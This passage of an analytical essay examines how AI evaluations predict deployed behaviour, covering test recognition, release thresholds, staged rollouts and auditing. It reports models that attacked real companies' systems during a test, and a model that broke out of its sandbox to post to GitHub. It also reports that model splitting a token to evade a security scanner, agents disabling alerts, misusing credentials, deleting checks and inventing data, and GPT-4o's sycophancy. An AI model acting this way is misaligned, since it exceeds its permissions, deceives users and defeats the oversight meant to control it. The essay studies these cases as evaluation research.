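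It is also unclear whether a correct guess would close the gap. If the 46.1% is an average that gives the six models equal weight, their average success rate in real work must have been between 56% and 84%. The 61.3% success rate for correct guesses could therefore match the rate in real work or be far below it. Some of the gap may be unrelated to guessing, because the tests only approximately matched the real cases and the warnings in the test may have been harder to interpret.

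The test predicted the models' ranking in real work better than it predicted how well each model would do there. According to OpenAI, models that did better in the test tended to do better in real work too, but six models provide only modest evidence.

### Two readings of the gap

Evaluators have usually worried that models behave well because they recognise a test, which makes them look safer than they are, and *WARP* supports this concern. The study of warnings instead supports the view that artificial scenarios provoke failures that real use would not.

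The two results may have a common explanation. Telling a browsing agent that it is being evaluated encourages it to look out for tricks. That is the correct response in a test of prompt injection, but in a test of whether the agent respects warnings, it would make the agent distrust the warning and lower its score. This would explain why a plain statement about evaluation helped in one study and did nothing in the other, but no one has tested the explanation directly, and the two studies used different models and tasks.

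If it is right, a developer can't correct for awareness with a single adjustment, or even be sure whether to adjust up or down without knowing what the model thought the test was about. The formula at the start of the section would need a separate failure rate for each objective the model might infer. There is even less evidence for chatbots. The published data don't show whether recognising the test widened or narrowed the gap between OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests and ordinary traffic.

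Current evidence doesn't justify treating either reading as the default. Ignoring the first is more dangerous, because an evaluator who wrongly dismisses it may approve an unsafe model. The second is supported by the better comparison with real use, but that comparison covers only one kind of decision in one company's agents.

### Real systems mistaken for tests

A model can also mistake something real for part of a test. This happened in 2026 during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, after a misunderstanding left the test environment connected to the internet. According to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the models being tested got into the systems of three real companies and at first took them for part of the exercise. One model realised that its target was real and stopped, but in the other two cases the model carried on.

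The models correctly recognised that they were in a test, but mistakenly believed that a company's real system was part of it. Because their instructions told them to attack the systems in the exercise, attacking that system seemed permissible. The connection had been open in 141,006 runs, so there was about one such case per 47,000 runs. This rate can't be applied to other settings, because most runs may have offered no route to a real target.

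Mistakes of this kind also matter in ordinary use, because a_production in the formula is not zero. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models mentioned an evaluation in up to 23.5% of the real cases, where a person was relying on the work. The researchers picked those cases because they resembled the test, so they are not typical. OpenAI's alignment researchers found confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of the company's internal Codex conversations. But an agent that ignores a warning in a simulation because it misunderstands the test's purpose could ignore one in someone's real files for the same reason.

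More realistic tests reduce the share of test items that a model recognises, but they don't change how it behaves towards real people. Training a model to act the same way whether or not it suspects a test would deal with both problems, because f₁ and f₀ would then be equal. A developer would have to measure both f₁ and f₀ to check that the training had worked.

### An experiment to separate the readings

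To separate the two readings, a researcher would have to vary the scenario and the model's belief independently. Half the cases would be replays of real work. The other half would be scenarios written for a test, matched so that the model faces the same decision and is equally likely to notice it. Within each half, the researcher would randomly add either a statement that the task is an evaluation or a neutral statement of the same length. In an invented example, the failure rates might come out like this:

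| Scenario | Added statement | If awareness makes models look safer | If artificial scenarios provoke failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real work, replayed | Neutral | 10% | 5% |
| Real work, replayed | "This is an evaluation" | 4% | 5% |
| Written for a test | Neutral | 5% | 15% |
| Written for a test | "This is an evaluation" | 4% | 15% |

In the third column, the statement has a large effect on real work but a small one on the written scenarios, because the model mostly recognises those as tests anyway. In the fourth, the statement has no effect, and the failures depend on the scenario. Real results would probably be a mixture, and the table would show how much each contributes.

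The researcher would also need to check that the statement changed how the model classified the situation, by asking a separate copy afterwards what the situation was. Without that check, a model that identified a test whichever statement it received would look like one whose behaviour doesn't depend on recognition. The graders should not see which statement the model received.

Further runs could test whether the objective a model infers affects its success. The researcher could keep the warning the same and change incidental details so that it looks more or less like a planted instruction. This avoids naming an objective, which would also give the model a hint. If models succeed less often as the resemblance grows, and their guesses about the objective change with it, the guesses are a likely cause.

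When failures are common, this doesn't need an unusual number of runs. About 280 in each row would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 4%. Rare failures need many more. If a statement halved GPT-5.4's harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000, a developer would need about 74,000 replayed conversations with the statement and as many without it to detect the effect. OpenAI's roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's period would be enough for that half of the experiment.

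## When an evaluation result can inform a release decision

A gap between a test and real use matters to a developer only if it could change the developer's decision. A forecast that is five times too low can be good enough for one decision but dangerous for another. Before a release, a developer may want to know whether the new model is worse than the old one, whether its failure rate is below a fixed limit, and whether it can fail severely at all. The developer may also want to decide whether to release it in stages.

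### The evidence each decision needs

A developer can check whether a new model is worse than the old one by replaying the same conversations with both and applying the same grader. The developer doesn't need to know the true rates if the set-up distorts both models' results equally, but this assumption is the one most likely to fail. A new model may misbehave in a way that the set-up suppresses, as GPT-5.4 did with calculator hacking, or in a way that no grader is designed to detect. Small samples can also hide a real difference. A developer would need about 124,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase from GPT-5.4's rate of 63.4 cases of harassment per 100,000.

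A fixed limit is more demanding because the developer needs the rate itself. A score on difficult prompts can't be used to estimate it, since the conversion factor varies so much between categories and models. A forecast from representative conversations, together with a record of how far earlier forecasts were from the outcomes, can be enough to decide. This assumes that the next forecast will be about as accurate as the previous ones, which may not be true if the new model has new abilities.

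A single success is enough to show that a severe failure is possible. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a demonstrated ability as a lower bound on what a model can do. It is less clear how well the ability carries over to other contexts, since a model that breaks into a practice network may still fail to break into a bank's network.

Proving that a model can't do something is much harder, because the developer has to assume that its testers were as persistent and inventive as later users will be. This assumption has often been wrong. Chan notes in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that people jailbroke GPT-4 shortly after its release. Researchers discovered only after GPT-3's release that models do much better on many tasks if they write out their reasoning step by step.

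Releasing in stages requires less evidence beforehand, since the developer can measure in the first stage what it couldn't forecast. But any harm in that stage has to be small or reversible, and someone has to notice it before the next stage begins. The second condition is more likely to fail. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, lists some long detection delays from 2026. In one case, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. A developer that widened access every two weeks would have done so five times before discovering a problem like that.

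### One forecast and two limits

Suppose a replay forecasts 12 bad replies per 100,000, and the forecast could be off by up to a factor of five in either direction. The true rate is then between 2.4 and 60. If the limit is 100, the model meets it, because the whole range is below 100. If the limit is 30, the model may or may not meet it, even though 12 is well below 30. The forecast would have to be accurate to within a factor of 2.5 to show that the model meets that limit.

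A developer may still have to decide whether to release a model, and the two possible mistakes are seldom equally serious. Chan points out that overestimating a model's safety may be worse than underestimating it, because the release could then do greater harm to society.

To include these costs, the developer needs probabilities as well as a range. If 95% of outcomes fall within a factor of five of the forecast, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then a forecast of 12 means about a 13% chance that the true rate exceeds 30 and about a 0.5% chance that it exceeds 100.

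Let P be the chance that the model exceeds the limit. Let k be the cost of releasing a model that exceeds it, divided by the cost of holding back a model that meets it. Releasing has the lower expected cost if:

P × k < 1 − P

which is the same as:

P < 1 / (1 + k)

The table shows the highest forecast that would justify a release at different values of k.

| Cost ratio k | Highest acceptable P | Highest forecast if the limit is 30 | Highest forecast if the limit is 100 |
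|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 100 |
| 5 | 17% | 14 | 45 |
| 10 | 9% | 10 | 33 |
| 100 | 1% | 4 | 15 |

A forecast of 12 justifies a release in every row if the limit is 100, but only in the first two rows if the limit is 30. With the lower limit, the answer changes when k reaches about 6.6. A developer and a regulator could therefore accept the same forecast and limit but disagree about the release because they disagree about k.

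The calculation also assumes that forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low, but GPT-5.4's observed rates for disallowed content added up to about 1.4 times the forecasts. Multiplying the forecast of 12 by 1.4 gives about 17, with a range of 3.4 to 84. The whole range is still below 100, but the chance of exceeding 30 rises to 24%, and a k only slightly above 3 would rule out a release.

Very large errors are a more serious problem. The bell curve implies that about one outcome in 10,000 will be at least 21 times the forecast, but this happened in one of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4. An error of that size would turn a forecast of 12 into an outcome of about 250, so the developer can conclude that the outcome will stay below even the limit of 100 only if it has good reason to think that the fivefold range covers this category.

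A small first stage of release could show whether the rate is below the limit of 30 per 100,000 better than any further analysis of the forecast. Suppose the developer gives the model to a random group of users and grades 40,000 replies. If six or fewer are bad, the upper 95% bound on the rate is just under 30 per 100,000. If the true rate is 12 per 100,000, the chance of such a result is about 79%. At ChatGPT's 2025 average of 26 messages per user per week, about 1,500 people would produce enough replies in a week. In practice, the trial would need to be somewhat larger because bad replies cluster among the same people.

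Even if the true rate were 60, the trial would expose people to only about 24 bad replies. Running it may be acceptable if the replies are rude, but it would be reckless if each one could help somebody make a weapon.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small group of ChatGPT users but still released a faulty model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

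OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it released a model update. Offline tests, which don't involve users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how people react to two versions of a product, users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

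The A/B test was highly realistic, with real users asking their own questions in the live product. Its weakness was that OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that flatters them. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, which OpenAI thinks weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The test was therefore partly measuring whether the model had learned to earn good ratings, so it wasn't an independent check on whether the training had gone wrong.

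OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday early usage and user feedback had made the model's sycophancy clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's account doesn't give the rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how large a change the tests had missed.

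OpenAI then changed its release process in several ways:

- It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks.
- It said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.
- It planned to offer some models early to users who volunteer to give feedback.
- It promised to publish known limitations with each update.

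Giving more weight to testers' impressions makes sense after this case, but one correct warning doesn't show how reliable those impressions are. If testers often feel that something is slightly off, giving their impressions more weight would delay many harmless updates. OpenAI could check their reliability by recording testers' verdicts before each release and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

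### The long-running model of 2026

A year later, a staged release worked better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) discusses a model that can work by itself for very long periods. Two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While using the model only internally, on a limited scale and under monitoring, OpenAI noticed kinds of misbehaviour that its existing tests had not revealed.

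In one case, the model was taking part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access. After an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead. A test that stopped after half an hour would have shown no breach by this model either.

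In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so that the scanner would not detect it. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not.

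OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in later use, but it gives no figures.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One of those misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it could run. If the low rating reflects the lack of damage, it understates how dangerous the command would be if it ran. OpenAI also notes that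 the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, because its choices vary and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works.

The blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing access and publishing the details, but objects that the new tests and safeguards mainly address failures OpenAI had already seen. He thinks the company is mostly catching the model's attempts to get around restrictions and has not removed its tendency to make them. He also finds no explanation of how OpenAI will detect behaviour it hasn't anticipated. He is right that the evidence is limited, because tests built from past incidents can show that a repair works on known failures, but the next model may fail in other ways.

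The episode is better evidence for starting with limited access, because OpenAI found the problems while few people were using the model. But even in a limited release, a model can do things that can't be undone. OpenAI quickly closed the submission on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The model had revealed only a useful training method, but if it had posted someone's private data, closing the submission would have come too late.

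### Combining fixed tests, monitoring and audits

In its statement of 3 December 2026 on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes three kinds of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. Each suits different decisions.

The fixed tests cover known risks, such as agents that mislead users, exceed their permissions or hide obstacles that prevent them from finishing a task. OpenAI uses them to compare generations of models, find regressions and check whether fixes have worked, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (РБК-Украина). They are therefore most useful for deciding whether a new model is worse than the old one on risks the tests already cover.

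Monitoring can reveal problems that aren't on the list. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of the statement, describes a case in which an OpenAI user told an agent not to send messages to Slack. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled a security alert. A test designer would be unlikely to anticipate that misunderstanding. Monitoring also lets a developer count failures in real use, and the developer needs that count for any decision about a limit.

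In the audits, AI agents try to make the model misbehave. HeadTopics reports that they have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, deleting checks that blocked them, and inventing substitute data without telling the user. These findings show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen in real use. According to РБК-Украина, the results depend on the auditors' access and resources.

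A developer can use an audit finding to decide which behaviour to measure. If an audit shows that a model sometimes invents data, the developer can write a grader for this behaviour and run it on replayed conversations to forecast how often it will occur after release. The developer can then add the case to its fixed tests and use the grader again after release. The long-running model's incidents also led to new tests, but those failures were found through monitoring.

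OpenAI also matches its safeguards to the stage of release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after external release. Internal use is a good test of coding agents, because OpenAI's employees do a lot of coding, but a poor test of how a chatbot responds to teenagers who ask about self-harm.

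In October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies published practices for preventing and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. According to TechRadar, the document is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate such agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. It recommends monitoring the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network. The Mitiga executive objects that this leaves out the accounts and access keys a deployed agent uses to act. If so, a developer that monitored only those four layers might miss an agent using someone else's credentials, which OpenAI's audits show can happen.

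### Public forecasts as a form of accountability

A regulator that has to rely on a developer's forecasts needs some idea of how accurate they are. Chan suggests measuring this with "prediction evaluations". A developer submits a model along with its test results. The regulator prepares more tests of the same kind and describes them in detail, but prevents the developer from running them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each one, and the regulator checks the predictions. If they are hardly better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

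For rare failures, "better than chance" is too low a standard. If a model passes 99% of the new tests, a developer who predicts a pass every time will be right 99% of the time without understanding anything about the model. Chan's other suggestion, to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size, is better. Williams and colleagues similarly compared their forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change.

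Chan also raises the possibility that prediction evaluations aren't worth the trouble. A developer that is unsure how well its results generalize could run a wider range of tests instead. That might reveal more failures, but a regulator still wouldn't know how much to trust the developer's claims about untested situations.

In Chan's scheme, a developer predicts the results of further tests, but it could predict them accurately and still be wrong about real use if all the tests are artificial in the same way. Scoring a forecast against production data avoids this problem. The score comes too late to inform the release decision, but it helps a regulator decide how far to trust the next forecast.

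A developer should publish a range with each forecast so that others can check whether the ranges are wide enough. If 95% of outcomes fall within a factor of five of the forecast, a release with 20 forecasts should have about one miss. If misses are independent, four or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so that many would suggest that the range is too narrow. The developer could avoid misses by publishing enormous ranges, but a range from 0.1 to 1,000 per 100,000 wouldn't show whether the rate is below any limit that a regulator is likely to set.

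A regulator may also want to penalize forecasts that understate a danger more heavily than those that overstate it, but Chan warns that this could encourage developers to exaggerate. He suggests judging the reasoning behind the forecasts as well, or penalizing developers who consistently overestimate. Alternatively, the regulator can score forecasts with a rule that rewards honest probabilities, like the loss that Williams and colleagues used, and take the greater harm from understated dangers into account when it chooses the highest acceptable P.

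None of this works unless someone other than the developer can verify the outcomes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors deep, secure access to companies' confidential information, and define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception at the highest level, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

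In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. If OpenAI gave an embedded assessor access to user data, the assessor could check a forecast by drawing its own sample of conversations after release and counting the failures. Staff from three of the four organizations helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argued for this kind of work.

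Developers also need to disclose failures that nobody forecast. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for this, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports can show what the forecasts left out. To calculate how often such behaviour occurs, a reader would also need to know how many sessions OpenAI searched.

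An evaluation result can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because models, the software around them and users' habits all change. They want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it relies on, and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The same rule would suit a published failure rate, which should lapse when the product gains a major new ability.

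### What to report beside a failure rate

*Toward a public science of model behavior* argues that evaluators need to agree on some core components, including realistic simulators, reliable judges and meaningful ways to compare systems. Readers need to know about each of these to interpret a failure rate. A developer that publishes one should therefore also state:

- **The count:** how many failures there were, out of how many items, replies, conversations or users.
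- **The inputs:** where they came from, when, how the developer selected them, and which users or products it left out.
- **The system:** the version of the model, its standing instructions and tools, and whether the outside safety layers were on.
- **The grader:** how often it misses failures and raises false alarms, measured on material where failures are about as rare as in use.
- **Test recognition:** how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and whether this changed its behaviour.
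- **The range of error:** how far earlier forecasts by the same method were from the outcomes, and in which direction.
- **The purpose:** which release decision the figure supports, and what changes would make it out of date.
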